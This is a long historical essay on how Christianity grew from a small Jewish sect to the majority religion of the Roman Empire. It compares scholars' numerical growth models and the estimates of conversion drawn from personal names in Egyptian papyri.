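# The growth of Christianity from a small sect to the Roman state religion

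## The Roman world and the evidence for early Christians

Christianity began around AD 30 as a group of a few dozen Jews in Jerusalem. They believed that Jesus of Nazareth, a travelling preacher whom the Roman governor Pontius Pilate had put to death on a charge of sedition, had risen from the dead and was the Messiah, the deliverer whom many Jews awaited. By about 400, perhaps half the people of the Roman Empire were Christians, the emperor was Christian, and his laws forbade sacrifice to the old gods.

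Historians have credited this growth to persuasion, to larger or healthier Christian families, to the way bishops ran their churches, to the money and privileges that emperors gave from 312, and to force. Imperial favour and force cannot explain the first 280 years, because no emperor before Constantine took the Christians' side. The English historian Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776) gave five causes: the Christians' intolerance of other worship, their doctrine of a future life, their miracles, their austere morals and their organization. In Calhoun, Kelhoffer and Rothschild's *Celebrating Arthur Darby Nock* (2021), Paula Fredriksen, a historian of ancient Christianity, points out that a classic explanation of 1933 still echoed Gibbon's list.

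### An empire of many gods

The empire held about 60 million people, most of them farmers, from Britain to Egypt and Syria. They worshipped many gods, which Fredriksen (2015) explains in *Why Should a “Law-Free” Mission Mean a “Law-Free” Apostle?* they inherited with their family and city, much as they inherited a language. A bride took on the gods of her husband's house, and an adopted son took on his new father's. Greek and Latin had no word that matches the modern "religion", and the words that translators render as "belief" or "piety" mostly meant loyalty to ancestral custom.

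The gods were also part of public business. Town councils, theatres and stadiums had altars, and festivals divided the year. The Christian writer Tertullian, who lived in Carthage around 200, complained that the gods were in oaths, contracts, school lessons and army standards. Magistrates and priests sacrificed for everybody, because people believed that good harvests and safe frontiers depended on it. Kinzig (2021) explains in *Christian Persecution in Antiquity* that when a harvest failed or an epidemic broke out, people therefore thought the most likely cause was that someone had neglected the gods, and that anyone who stayed away from the sacrifices came under suspicion. The state kept no list of approved cults. It sponsored some and tolerated the others as long as they caused no disorder.

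Worshippers in this system did not have to choose one god over the others. A man in Rome could sacrifice to Jupiter, join the devotees of the Egyptian goddess Isis and keep up the shrine in his hallway, and nobody would have seen a contradiction.

### Jews, god-fearers and the first non-Jewish Christians

Jews were the main exception, since their god demanded that they worship no other. By the first century many lived outside Judaea, in cities around the Mediterranean, and took a full part in city life. In an essay for Harvey, DesRosiers and colleagues' *A Most Reliable Witness* (2015), Fredriksen cites a first-century inscription, dedicated to Hermes and Heracles, that lists two young Jews, Jesus son of Antiphilos and Eleazar son of Eleazar, among the trainees of a gymnasium. Most Jews, however, seem not to have taken part in public sacrifice. Their neighbours grumbled but generally put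 up with this, since Jews, like everyone else, were following the customs of their ancestors.

Non-Jews also visited synagogues, gave money to them, and rested on the Sabbath, while still worshipping their own gods. Historians call these people god-fearers, after a Greek term in some of the sources. Julia Severa, who paid for a building for the Jews of Acmonia in Asia Minor, is one example. Ross Kraemer objects that scholars have turned a loose word, which often just meant "pious", into a fixed class of people, and that the motives of the people it describes must have varied. Fredriksen replies that the word's looseness is a reason to keep it, because the behaviour was loose as well. Schwartz (2026), in *Jews and Godfearers*, takes a middle position, that the phenomenon gets more attention in scholarship than in the ancient sources but surely existed.

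The most famous document is a marble block from Aphrodisias, a city in Asia Minor, with two inscriptions that name 68 Jews, three full converts to Judaism and 54 god-fearers. Nine town councillors head the list of god-fearers in the Posen Library's translation, *Greek Inscription on Marble from Aphrodisias, Asia Minor*. The first editors cautiously preferred a date around 200. Chaniotis, in *The Jews of Aphrodisias* (2002), favoured the fourth or fifth century because 22 of the names appear 44 times in material from the first two centuries and 229 times in material from the fourth. If Chaniotis is right, the inscriptions are not evidence of what synagogues were like when Christianity began, and some of the god-fearers may even have been Christians.

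The letters of Paul are better evidence for the first century. Paul was a Jew who first harassed the followers of Jesus and then joined them in the mid-30s. He wrote in the 50s to people who had until recently worshipped other gods, yet he expected them to understand references to Moses, David, the prophets and the Messiah. Non-Jews who already spent time in synagogues would have understood these references, and Fredriksen (2019), in *A Response*, thinks that most of the early non-Jewish members came from this group.

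Paul made new demands of his non-Jewish converts. They had to give up every other god, which no synagogue required of its non-Jewish visitors, and live by the moral core of the Jewish law. But they were not to become Jews, so the men had to refuse circumcision. Fredriksen traces this combination to a strand of Jewish prophecy in which the other nations turn to Israel's god at the end of the age without becoming Jews. Paul believed that the end had begun, so he needed his converts to remain non-Jews. On the older and still common reading, Paul had dropped the Jewish law altogether, for himself as well as his converts, and synagogues punished him as an apostate.

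Fredriksen's main argument against that reading is that synagogues already welcomed uncircumcised visitors, so their presence alone could hardly have given offence. In her view, the danger was that if people were drawn away from their gods, the gods might punish the city and its citizens might then turn on the Jews. This is a reconstruction, since Paul says he received thirty-nine lashes in synagogues on five occasions but does not say why. Kinzig offers the simpler explanation that missionaries were competing with established congregations by gathering followers at their edges.

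Christians took some time to agree on what to require of non-Jewish converts. According to the Acts of the Apostles, a Christian account of the first decades, the leaders in Jerusalem asked them only to avoid meat from sacrifices, blood and certain sexual practices. Non-Jews soon made up the majority of Christians. Joining now demanded less of a man than becoming a Jew, but far more than joining the devotees of Isis, because he had to stop honouring the gods of his family and city. Unlike a Jew, he could not defend this as ancestral custom.

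Jews and Christians were slower to separate in daily life. Around 230 the theologian Origen told Christians in Caesarea, on the coast of Palestine, not to bring to church the questions they had heard in synagogue the day before. John Chrysostom, preaching in Antioch in 387, attacked Christians who kept the Jewish fasts.

### Conversion, and who counts as a Christian

The standard terms for this, conversion and adhesion, come from Arthur Darby Nock, a Harvard historian of religion whose 1933 explanation echoed Gibbon. Nock defined conversion as "a deliberate turning from indifference or from an earlier form of piety to another", by someone who feels that the old way was wrong. Adhesion meant taking up a new worship alongside the old ones. Nock's *Conversion* (1933) classes the cults of Isis and of Mithras, who also had devotees in many provinces, as adhesion. Their worshippers formed local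 associations and had no worldwide church. Judaism, Christianity and, in its way, philosophy called for conversion.

Scholars have criticized Nock's account of conversion for decades. Fredriksen thinks that he made too much of inner conviction, a modern and rather Protestant idea of religion. Christopher Mount notes that Nock's examples come from literary accounts of educated men, such as Justin and Augustine, and that most converts left no account. John Kloppenborg, another contributor to the volume by Calhoun and colleagues, would keep the word "conversion" for any cult, Christian or not, that meets four conditions: the god offers substantial benefits, the bond lasts, the worshipper accepts continuing costs, and there is a group to belong to.

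The outward half of Nock's distinction is the useful one for studying the growth of Christianity, because neighbours could see whether someone still sacrificed, while nobody can recover what went on in a convert's mind in 150. The distinction also matters for counting worshippers, since a new devotee of Isis could go on worshipping Jupiter, but a Christian who kept the rules stopped worshipping all other gods.

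Early Christians are hard to count because many did not keep the church's rules. A count of the baptized leaves out people still receiving the instruction that came before baptism, and those who put baptism off for years, as Constantine did until the last weeks of his life. A count of everyone who attended includes these learners and the merely curious. A count of those who called themselves Christians depends on who was asking and how dangerous the answer might be, and it includes groups whom the bishops rejected as heretics.

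Éric Rebillard, in Bøgh's *Conversion and Initiation in Antiquity* (2015), describes Christians in Tertullian's Carthage for whom the faith mattered on some occasions and not on others. Many of them did not think it had any bearing on their occupation. Tertullian insisted that it did, and the books that survive are his. Strict and loose definitions of "Christian" could easily give totals for the same town that differ by a factor of two or more, even if the evidence contained no errors.

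### What survives, and who wrote it

Most of the written evidence comes from educated Christian men, many of them clergy. The oldest texts are Paul's letters. Acts, written around 90 to 100, presents Jews as the cause of most of the missionaries' troubles and portrays Roman officials favourably. Historians disagree about how far to trust it. The second-century apologies are defences of Christianity addressed to emperors or educated readers. Cyprian, bishop of Carthage until his execution in 258, left letters written during a persecution. Eusebius, a bishop in Palestine, brought out successive editions of a *History of the Church* between 313 and 325, drawing on many earlier documents. It is indispensable, but it gives the viewpoint of the Christians who prevailed.

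The works of Christianity's opponents survived less well. The philosopher Celsus wrote a long attack on the Christians around 170, which survives only in the excerpts that Origen quoted to refute them. Porphyry, a better scholar, wrote fifteen volumes against the Christians around 300, and in 448 two Christian emperors ordered the work destroyed.

Accounts of martyrs need the most care. The "acts" take the form of court records, largely in dialogue, while the "passions" narrate events from arrest to execution. The form doesn't show whether an account is reliable, since a forger could imitate a transcript and a passion could come from an eyewitness. Kinzig lists the usual tests: whether other ancient writers quote the text, whether names, official titles and dates fit the period, whether the theology belongs to a later age, and whether the plot depends on miracles.

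Candida Moss argued in *The Myth of Persecution* (2013) that Christians largely invented their story of constant martyrdom. Kinzig disagrees, because ancient historians of every kind embellished real events, and because Cyprian and Eusebius saw some of what they describe. Yet Kinzig concedes that many tales of mass execution have no basis in fact, and largely agrees with Moss that persecution in the strict sense was infrequent.

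Documents not written for posterity help to correct the literary sources. Private letters, tax lists and certificates of sacrifice survive on papyrus, though nearly all of them come from Egypt, where the dry soil preserved them. Gravestones give the names, and sometimes the faith, of people whose families could afford a stone. Laws on religion survive mainly in the Theodosian Code, a collection of imperial laws published in 438, which records what emperors ordered but not whether anyone obeyed.

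Archaeology provides very little evidence of Christians before the third century. Early Christians met in private houses and rented rooms, had no temples or cult statues, and used the same lamps, rings and tombs as their neighbours, so excavators have almost nothing to identify them by. The earliest securely identified church is a house at Dura-Europos, a garrison town on the Euphrates, which its owners or congregation converted around 240. One of the oldest surviving pictures of Christian worship is a mocking graffito scratched into a wall on the Palatine Hill in Rome, probably around 200. It shows a man raising a hand to a crucified figure with an ass's head, above a caption in bad Greek saying roughly that Alexamenos worships God. The scarcity of remains from before the third century would fit a considerably larger movement almost as well as a tiny one.

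### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| c. 30 | Pontius Pilate has Jesus executed in Jerusalem. |
| 64 | Fire destroys much of Rome; the emperor Nero blames the Christians and kills many of them. |
| c. 112 | Pliny, governor of Bithynia and Pontus on the Black Sea, asks the emperor Trajan how to deal with Christians. |
| 249–251 | The emperor Decius reigns and orders the empire's inhabitants to sacrifice to the gods. |
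| 303–313 | Diocletian and his fellow emperors begin the "Great Persecution"; it ends in general toleration. |
| 312 | Constantine captures Rome and credits the Christian god with the victory. |
| 325 | Constantine summons bishops to Nicaea, in Asia Minor, to settle a dispute over doctrine. |
| 361–363 | Julian, the last emperor to reject Christianity, tries to revive the traditional cults. |
| 380 | Theodosius I orders his subjects to follow the faith of the bishops of Rome and Alexandria. |
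| 391–392 | Theodosius I bans sacrifice and forbids entry to the temples. |
| 438 | Theodosius II publishes the Theodosian Code. |
| 529 | Justinian forbids the teaching of philosophy at Athens, where the old gods still had defenders. |

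## Estimates of how many Christians there were, AD 30 to 400

No ancient source gives a count of the Christians in the empire. The few numbers that do survive look inflated. Acts has thousands of people in Jerusalem joining within months of the crucifixion. Origen, writing in the middle of the third century, offers no number at all and says only that Christians were obviously few at the beginning. The totals that historians use are therefore modern estimates, and most of them come from the same method. A scholar picks a plausible number for an early date and another for a late date, then works out how fast the group must have grown to get from one to the other. The formula is the one for compound interest:

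N(t) = N0 × (1 + g)^(t/10)

N0 is the number of Christians at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the growth rate per decade, written as a fraction. If g is 0.4, or 40%, a group of 1,000 grows to 1,400 after ten years and 1,960 after twenty.

### Stark's 40% per decade

Rodney Stark, an American sociologist who had spent years studying new religious movements, made this method famous with *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). In an extract on Barnes & Noble's site, he describes the exercise as exploring "the arithmetic of the possible". Scholars might need a new theory of conversion if Christianity could only have succeeded by growing at rates unknown in modern times, but existing theories would do if ordinary rates were enough.

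Stark started with 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and aimed for about 6 million in 300, which is 10% of an empire of 60 million. Growth of 40% per decade over those 26 decades multiplies the starting number by about 6,300, giving 6.3 million. This rate equals 3.4% a year, with a doubling time of about 21 years.

The result surprised many people, who had assumed that such growth required miracles or mass conversions. Bart Ehrman, an American historian of early Christianity, explains on his blog that on average every ten Christians had to bring in only four more people in ten years. This is a slight underestimate, because the group also had to replace its dead. If half of those who reached 15 were dead by 50, as demographers suppose for the ancient world, a group lost nearly a fifth of its adults each decade. Ten Christians then had to find about six new ones in that time, which is still a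 modest target.

The starting figure of 1,000 Christians in 40 is little more than a guess, but a tenfold error in it would change the growth rate by only 12 or 13 percentage points per decade. Reaching 6 million by 300 takes growth of about 40% per decade from 1,000, 28% from 10,000, and 53% from 100. Conversely, a small error in the rate produces an enormous error in the total, so nobody can calculate the number of Christians from another movement's growth rate.

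Stark tested the plausibility of his growth rate by comparing it with that of the Mormon church, which was founded in New York State in 1830 and had grown by about 43% per decade. From 1880 to 1980 the church grew at the same rate Stark needed for the early Christians, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Much of its growth came through friends and relatives rather than through preaching to strangers.

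The comparison is weaker than it looks. Readers of Ehrman's blog pointed out that Mormons had large families, that they recruited among people who already believed in Jesus and the Bible, and that the American population was growing by 3% or more a year when their church began. The population of the Roman Empire was roughly stationary, so Christians could grow only by raising their share of it, while a Mormon church that kept a constant share of the American population would have grown rapidly. The Mormon growth also covered 150 years, compared with 260 for the Christians. Another reader recalled that in the 1980s Stark extended the Mormon curve to forecast more than 200 million members by 2080. Other sociologists have since challenged that forecast, partly because it relied on the church's own membership figures.

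Stark's curve for the Christians gives impossible numbers if extended far enough. It gives 34 million in 350, more than half the empire. It passes 60 million, the whole population, in about 367, and reaches 182 million in 400. Growth must have slowed at some point, so a single rate cannot describe the whole period.

### What the small numbers imply

In "Christian Number and Its Implications" (1998), the Cambridge Roman historian Keith Hopkins used Stark's curve to work out what would follow if its figures were roughly right (Heller has published long extracts). He called the figures "numerical metaphors" and denied that anyone could measure Christian growth precisely. The curve gives about 7,000 Christians in the year 100, or one person in 8,500 in the empire, and a little over 200,000 in 200, still only about a third of 1%. For most of this time Christians were too few for the Roman government,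 or most Jews, to care about, although Christian writers could truthfully say that their numbers were growing fast.

Hopkins also estimated how many of the 7,000 could have written the Christian books. He assumed that 30% were adult men, which makes 2,100. If a fifth of the men could read and write at some level, there were 420 of them, and if 2% of the men could write fluent, skilled Greek, there were 42. With a hundred or so communities of about seventy members each, most would have had no accomplished writer. The same calculation gives more than a thousand such men by the end of the second century, enough for each community to have an educated leader. Hopkins suggested that this affected how the office of bishop developed, and that the scarcity of teachers in the early groups encouraged each of them to be dogmatic.

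As Hopkins said, the figure of 42 is not authoritative, but the argument holds even if it is far off. If there were ten times as many Christians in AD 100 as estimated, only about 400 of them in the whole Mediterranean world would have been skilled writers.

Hopkins also calculated that at any time about two-fifths of adult Christians had joined within the previous ten years. If a group of 1,000 adults grew to 1,400 in ten years, about 820 of the original members would still be alive, and the other 580, or 41% of the group, would be newcomers. Hopkins treated the newcomers as converts, but some must have been the children of Christians reaching adulthood, so two-fifths is an upper limit on the share of converts. Even a quarter would have put a heavy burden on the established members who had to teach them. Hopkins thought this was one reason Christians defined themselves by short statements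 of belief, which a newcomer could learn much faster than the detailed observances of Jewish law.

### Ehrman's stages and Lucero's curve

Ehrman accepted Stark's method but not Stark's numbers. His *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018) includes an appendix that starts with about 20 people in the year 30, the men and women who Ehrman thinks came to believe in the resurrection in the first weeks. He considers 1,000 by the year 40 too many, and 34 million by 350 too many as well. To get from 20 people to half the empire without overshooting, he let the rate fall in stages:

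- 300% per decade from 30 to 60, so that the number quadruples every ten years: 80 in 40, 320 in 50 and 1,280 in 60;
- 60% per decade from 60 to 100, which gives about 8,400;
- 34% per decade from 100 to 300, which gives about 2.9 million, just under 5% of the empire;
- 26% per decade from 300 to 400, which gives about 29.5 million.

The later totals agree with other scholars' figures. In *Spatial constraints on the diffusion of religious innovations*, Fousek, Kaše and colleagues use a computer model of how congregations spread from city to city. They work with 7,000 to 10,000 Christians in AD 100 and 2.5 to 3.5 million in 300, which they call rather conservative. Ehrman attributes an estimate of about 30 million in 400 to Ramsay MacMullen, a social historian of Rome, and prefers it to the faster growth on Stark's curve.

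The estimates for the early stages are much less secure. The rate of 300% per decade depends almost entirely on the assumption that there were 20 believers at the start. Paul, writing in the 50s, says that the risen Jesus appeared to more than 500 followers at once. Ehrman does not accept that so many believed at the beginning, but if they did, growth of only 37% per decade would have been enough to reach 1,280 in 60, and there would have been no early burst of growth.

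Two Roman writers also describe more Christians than these totals easily allow. Tacitus, writing about fifty years later, says that Nero had a huge multitude of Christians convicted in Rome after the fire of 64. Ehrman's rates give about 1,500 Christians in the entire empire at that time. Pliny told Trajan around 112 that many people in his province were at risk of prosecution, when the same rates give about 12,000 Christians across the empire. Tacitus may have exaggerated, and Pliny may have met an unusual local concentration. Ehrman acknowledges that actual growth was less steady than his estimates, and treats every rate as an average over a long period of ups and downs.

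Jorge Lucero (2021), in *Subexponential growth of early Christianity*, replaced Ehrman's steps with one smooth curve. Lucero, a computer scientist at the University of Brasília, proposed

ln y = 0.731√(t − 30) + 3.008

where y is the number of Christians, t is the year AD and ln is the natural logarithm. Under Stark's formula the logarithm of the number rises in a straight line, by the same amount every decade. Here it rises with the square root of the time since 30, so each decade adds less to it than the decade before. The growth rate falls from 910% per decade in the year 40 to 21% in 400. Mathematicians call such growth subexponential, meaning that it eventually falls behind growth at any constant rate, however low.

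Epidemics give some reason to expect a curve of this general kind. Several, including those of HIV, Ebola and COVID-19, grew subexponentially in their early stages, which researchers attribute partly to clustering in people's contacts. Once an infected person's circle has caught the disease, further contacts within it produce no new cases. The spread of a belief between friends and relatives might well slow down for the same reason.

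| Year | Stark, 40% per decade | Ehrman, in stages | Lucero's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 80 | 200 |
| 60 | 1,960 | 1,280 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 7,500 | 8,400 | 9,200 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 157,000 | 280,000 |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 680,000 | 1.0 million |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 2.9 million | 3.4 million |
| 350 | 34 million | 9.3 million | 9.7 million |
| 400 | 182 million | 29.5 million | 26.1 million |

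Lucero's curve lies close to Ehrman's totals, with a typical error of 19%, but a close fit was almost guaranteed. Lucero fitted the curve to four of Ehrman's estimates: 20 Christians in AD 30, 1,000 to 1,500 in 60, 2 to 3 million in 300 and 30 million in 400. The curve has three adjustable numbers, which is enough for a formula of roughly the right shape to pass near any four points that rise and gradually level off. One of the three, the starting year, ended up at AD 30, the latest value Lucero allowed. He also tried a formula in which the population grows as the fifth power of time. It too has three adjustable numbers, but its error was 36% and it gave only 13.8 million Christians in 400. The test can therefore rule out some shapes, but it cannot show that any of Ehrman's four estimates is right.

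The curve also has no ceiling. If it continues past 400, it exceeds 60 million in about 445, only some eighty years after Stark's does. Well before either Ehrman or Lucero, Adam Schor weighed the advantages and dangers of this kind of modelling in *Conversion by the numbers* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Religious History*. The main advantage is that a formula forces historians to say how many people they mean by "few" or "many", and the main danger is that a smooth curve makes a guess look more like a measurement.

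### Did growth speed up after Constantine?

Ehrman found that Constantine's support for the church from 312 had no visible effect on the pattern of growth. His estimated growth rate falls from 34% before 300 to 26% after it. Lucero thinks the curve supports this view, since a single formula describes growth from a handful of Christians to many millions with no extra factor for the fourth century.

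But only one of Lucero's four points is later than 312. A speed-up would show as a higher growth rate after 300 than before it, and both rates depend on the number of Christians in 300, which nobody knows.

If there were 1,000 Christians in 40 and 30 million in 400, their number grew by an average of 33% per decade. At a constant rate, there would have been about 1.7 million in 300, or 2.9% of the empire's population. A lower true figure for 300 would mean that growth sped up afterwards, and a higher one that it slowed down.

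| Christians in 300 | Share of the empire | Growth per decade, 40 to 300 | Growth per decade, 300 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 1% | 28% | 48% |
| 1.2 million | 2% | 31% | 38% |
| 1.7 million | 2.9% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 million | 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 6 million | 10% | 40% | 17% |

Whether growth slowed or sped up in the century when emperors began to support the church depends on the estimate chosen for 300. Stark's 10% implies that it slowed sharply, while 1% implies that it sped up by about two-thirds.

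The end point matters too. If only a quarter of the empire was Christian by 400, the break-even falls to about 1 million.

Even if the growth rate fell, Constantine may still have made a difference, because growth would have slowed anyway as Christians ran out of people to convert. The usual way to allow for this is a logistic curve, which assumes that new converts come from meetings between Christians and non-Christians, so that growth starts at a nearly constant rate and slows as non-Christians become scarce. A logistic curve from 1,000 Christians in 40 to half the empire in 400 passes through about 2.7 million in 300, or 4.5% of the empire. Compared with this curve, Ehrman's 3 million implies hardly any change after 300, whereas compared with a constant rate it implies a marked slowdown. Lucero's formula, fitted exactly to 20 people in 30 and 30 million in 400, gives 3.8 million in 300.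 By that standard, 3 million would mean that growth in the fourth century ran somewhat ahead of its earlier trend. The same estimate can therefore imply a slowdown, no real change or a speed-up, depending on what one thinks would have happened without Constantine.

Peter Turchin, in *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, makes the best case that Christianity grew by a single process. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical change, fitted a logistic curve to the share of Christian names in Egyptian papyri. He later found that the same curve matched the share of Christians in a list of high office-holders from about 330 to 455, which a German historian had compiled for other reasons. He concluded that the mechanism of growth did not change in the fourth century. A logistic curve rises slowly and then steeply, so a sudden rise does not require a new mechanism.

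This is better evidence than Lucero's, because Turchin's data are the religion of office-holders rather than anyone's estimates of the total. But emperors chose the office-holders, and Christian emperors had reasons to prefer Christians, so the data are a poor measure of how the faith would have spread without imperial help. Turchin also reports that conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain followed a logistic curve at a similar rate, taking about three centuries to go from small numbers to near saturation. Muslims ruled both countries during that time. If conversion follows the same curve whether or not the rulers share the new faith, the shape of the curve cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

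Peter Heather, a historian at King's College London, is the most outspoken defender of a low figure. He told the Heartland Institute's *Ill Literacy* podcast that Christians cannot have been more than 1 or 2% of the empire before Constantine's conversion, and that many regions had no organized Christian community. According to Shortform's summary of his book *Christendom* (2022), he bases his argument on the distribution of bishoprics, archaeology and the growth of modern religious movements, and thinks that Christians were a small percentage even in relatively Christian North Africa. He also thinks, according to a review of the book in the New York Review of Books, that the Christianization of the Roman world began in earnest only under Theodosius I, from 379, and spread from the top of society downwards.

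On Heather's figures, the church grew from between 600,000 and 1.2 million Christians in 312 to 30 million in 400. That required growth of 44 to 56% per decade, compared with 27 to 30% in the centuries before. Few historians of the period would deny that emperors had some part in growth on that scale. The evidence for the low starting figure is the weak point. A map of bishoprics shows where Christians had organized themselves, but not how many people each bishop led, and the archaeology of this period misses Christians who met in ordinary houses. Heather is surely right that 10% is not an established fact, but it is much less clear that he can exclude 5%.

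Both sides can agree that, even on Stark's high figure for 300, at least 24 million people became Christians between 300 and 400, four times as many as in the whole period before. Hopkins concluded that many of these conversions must have been superficial, and that being a Christian meant something different for most people by the end of the century.

### Did the Christians fit into the cities?

Historians have generally described early Christianity as a religion of the cities. Thomas Robinson, in *Who were the first Christians?* (2017), argues that this view is incompatible with the usual estimates of the number of Christians. He uses an estimate that about 10% of the empire's people, or 6 million, lived in cities. If there were 6 million Christians by 300 and nearly all of them lived in cities, then nearly every city dweller was a Christian, but Jews and worshippers of the traditional gods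 lived there too. Robinson concludes that a large part of the early church, perhaps most of it, lived in the countryside.

Robinson's argument depends on the urban share of the population. Patheos' *The First Christians and the Urban Thesis* points out that his preface puts at least 80% of people in the countryside. That leaves up to 20%, or 12 million people, in the cities, and 6 million Christians would be half of them. At 15%, the share Hopkins assumed, they would be two-thirds. Even half is hard to believe for the year 300, shortly before the emperors launched their harshest persecution, but it isn't the arithmetical absurdity that Robinson describes.

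Some Christians certainly lived in villages. Pliny reported them there around 112. Fousek and colleagues accept that historians should not overlook rural Christians, but still think cities were the centres of Christian life and communication.

If Robinson's calculation is right that 6 million is too many for a largely urban church, the church may have been less urban, or there may have been fewer Christians. On Hopkins's estimate of the urban share of the population, Ehrman's 3 million Christians would be a third of townspeople if they all lived in towns, which is high but perhaps possible in the eastern provinces. Heather's upper figure of 1.2 million would be 13%, so all of them could have lived in towns. Robinson, in *Christians in the Roman countryside*, an extract from the book, warns against trusting any of these totals, since the numbers for the empire's population, its Jews and its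 Christians are all guesses. His argument therefore shows more clearly that the two common beliefs, in a largely urban church and in 6 million Christians, conflict than which one is false. To choose between 1 million and 6 million, historians need evidence independent of the growth curves, and most of what exists comes from Egypt.

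## Counts from names, tombstones and church rolls in Egypt and Rome

Tens of thousands of everyday documents on papyrus survive from Egypt, such as tax registers, leases and receipts. They seldom mention anyone's religion, because the intended readers already knew it (Brand and Scheerlinck 2023, *Religious Identifications in Late Antique Papyri*). But the documents are full of personal names, and from the later third century a growing number of Egyptians had names like John and Mary.

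### Bagnall's count

In *Religious Conversion and Onomastic Change* (1982), the American papyrologist Roger Bagnall used personal names to estimate how fast Egypt became Christian. He borrowed the idea from the historian Richard Bulliet, who had traced conversion to Islam through the names in Arabic biographies. Bagnall took dated documents that list many people and worked out what share of them had Christian names. Because converts hardly ever changed their names, he multiplied that share to allow for the many Christians with ordinary names.

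Suppose a tax register from 313 lists 200 people, and 24 of them, or 12%, have Christian names. If two out of three Christians had such names, the historian multiplies 12% by 1.5 to include the rest, and estimates that 18% of the people listed were Christian.

The blog Evangelical Textual Criticism lists Bagnall's results for seven years. The last column shows what share of the whole empire would have been Christian in those years at Stark's growth rate of 40% per decade.

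| Year | Egypt, Bagnall's estimate of 1982 | Whole empire, Stark's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 274 | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 275 | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| 278 | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 310 | 18% | 15% |
| 313 | 18% | 16% |
| 318 | 50% | 19% |
| 353 | 78% | 62% |

Some of these changes are too abrupt to be real. The Christians of Egypt surely did not multiply more than fivefold between 274 and 275. The rise from 18% to 50% between 313 and 318 must come largely from differences between the documents, or from mistakes in dating them. Although it directly follows the general toleration of 313, most adults on a list of 318 had names that their parents had chosen before 300, so conversions after 313 could barely have shown up yet.

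The Polish historian Ewa Wipszycka raised several objections, first in *La valeur de l'onomastique pour l'histoire de la christianisation de l'Egypte* (Wipszycka 1986). She thought Bagnall counted too many names as Christian, especially the names of saints. Phoibammon, for instance, combines the names of the Greek god Phoebus and the Egyptian god Amun. It later became popular among Christians because two martyrs had borne it, but it is no evidence that a man living in 300 was Christian.

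Wipszycka also objected that Bagnall had taken his multiplier from documents of the sixth to eighth centuries. By then almost everyone in Egypt was Christian, so the share of Christians with Christian names can be measured directly. In 300 a large share of Christians were converts whose parents had worshipped other gods, and far fewer of them would have had such names. If she was right, the early estimates are too low.

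She also pointed out that whole villages may have converted together. Dosoo notes in *Magical Names* (2024) that the papers of one such village could therefore give a badly wrong picture of the rest of Egypt. This would explain some of the jumps in the table.

Bagnall replied in *Conversion and Onomastics* (1987). By then other scholars had redated one of the documents he had used, so he lowered his estimate of how fast Christianity grew.

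### The larger count of 2013

Depauw and Clarysse (2013) were the first to test the method on other data. In *How Christian was Fourth Century Egypt?*, they applied an adapted version to every personal name in fourth-century documentary texts on papyrus and potsherds. They found that 20 to 30% of Egyptians were Christian around 313 and that Christians became a majority around 350, which is close to Bagnall's revised figures of 1987. Dosoo's article puts their date for the majority in the mid-fifth century. This must be a slip, since they give 350 in their own summary, and elsewhere Dosoo takes them to mean that just under half of Egyptians were Christian in 357–359.

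If the Christian share of the population rose from 20–30% in 313 to 50% in 350, it grew by 15 to 28% per decade. That is much slower than the growth in Bagnall's first series and close to the 26% that Ehrman assumed for the empire in the fourth century.

Mark Depauw and Willy Clarysse, of the University of Leuven, used a stricter list of names than Bagnall had. It includes names from the Old and New Testaments, names that honour an unnamed "God", such as Theodora, and names built on Christian ideas, such as Anastasios, from the Greek for resurrection. They left out the names of saints and those of Christian emperors, which may only show loyalty to the dynasty. Old Testament names could also belong to Jews, but few Jews remained in Egypt after the Romans crushed the revolts of 115–117.

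A shorter list of names covers fewer Christians, so it needs a larger multiplier. Depauw and Clarysse used 3 to 5 for people born in the fourth century and 2.5 to 3 for the first decades of the fifth, while Dosoo gives Bagnall's multiplier as 1.7. Data on bishops, who were certainly Christian, give some support to Depauw and Clarysse's range. The list included the names of 19.4% of fourth-century bishops and 32.8% of fifth-century bishops, and dividing one by these shares gives multipliers of about 5 and 3.

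The same calculation does not work for the third century. About 10.5% of bishops then had Christian names, which implies a multiplier of 9 or 10, and no known second-century bishop had one. A second-century register without Christian names might therefore have listed no Christians or a good many.

Two extended families of textile traders shared a house in the oasis village of Kellis in the late fourth century. Their letters show that they were Manichaeans, followers of the prophet Mani, who seem to have thought of themselves at least partly as Christians. Six of the 36 people in the household had recognizably Christian names, and five of those six belonged to one family. The other family kept using old Egyptian names, such as Pamour and Pshai. Someone counting Christians by name would have identified one family and almost entirely missed the other.

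### Does a Christian name make a Christian?

In *Onomastic Statistics and the Christianization of Egypt*, David Frankfurter (2014), a historian of Egyptian religion, accepted that the new count improved on Bagnall's but raised the more basic questions of what counted as "being Christian" and why parents chose a new kind of name. They might have wanted magical protection for the child, or simply a name that sounded modern. Egyptians who used such names continued to wear amulets, sleep at shrines in the hope of a revealing dream, and offer clay figurines of women. In Frankfurter's view, saying that Egypt was 95% Christian obscures these motives and practices.

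Depauw and Clarysse replied briefly to Frankfurter in *Christian Onomastics* (2015). They say he treats Christianity as "analogue", a matter of degree, while they treat it as "digital", so that a person either is a Christian or isn't. They do not claim that the method works for any given individual.

The evidence favours them on one narrow point, that people with clearly Christian names were seldom non-Christians. According to Dosoo, scholars have apparently found fewer than five demonstrable exceptions in forty years of debate, although exceptions are hard to find because a person's religion is usually unknown. Frankfurter's broader point still holds, as Tertullian's complaints about the Christians of Carthage show.

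Modern surveys have the same difficulty. About 70% of Norwegians identify as Lutherans, but fewer than 25% say they believe in God and fewer than 5% go to church regularly. Dosoo suggests treating each name as evidence of something the parents did. The counts would then show how quickly it became normal for Egyptian parents to choose a Christian name, but not how often the family prayed.

### Names in amulets and curses

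Egyptians also paid scribes and ritual specialists to write amulets against illness, curses on their enemies and love spells. These texts name the client or victim, usually with his or her mother, and none of the earlier counts had used them.

Shandruk (2012), in *Christian Use of Magic in Late Antique Egypt*, examined 70 magical texts from the first to the sixth century and identified 28 of the clients as Christian. After he applied a multiplier of 1.5, Christians made up 64% of the clients by the fourth to fifth century and 83% by the fifth to sixth. He borrowed his criteria from Bagnall's first article, but his dates are closer to those of Depauw and Clarysse.

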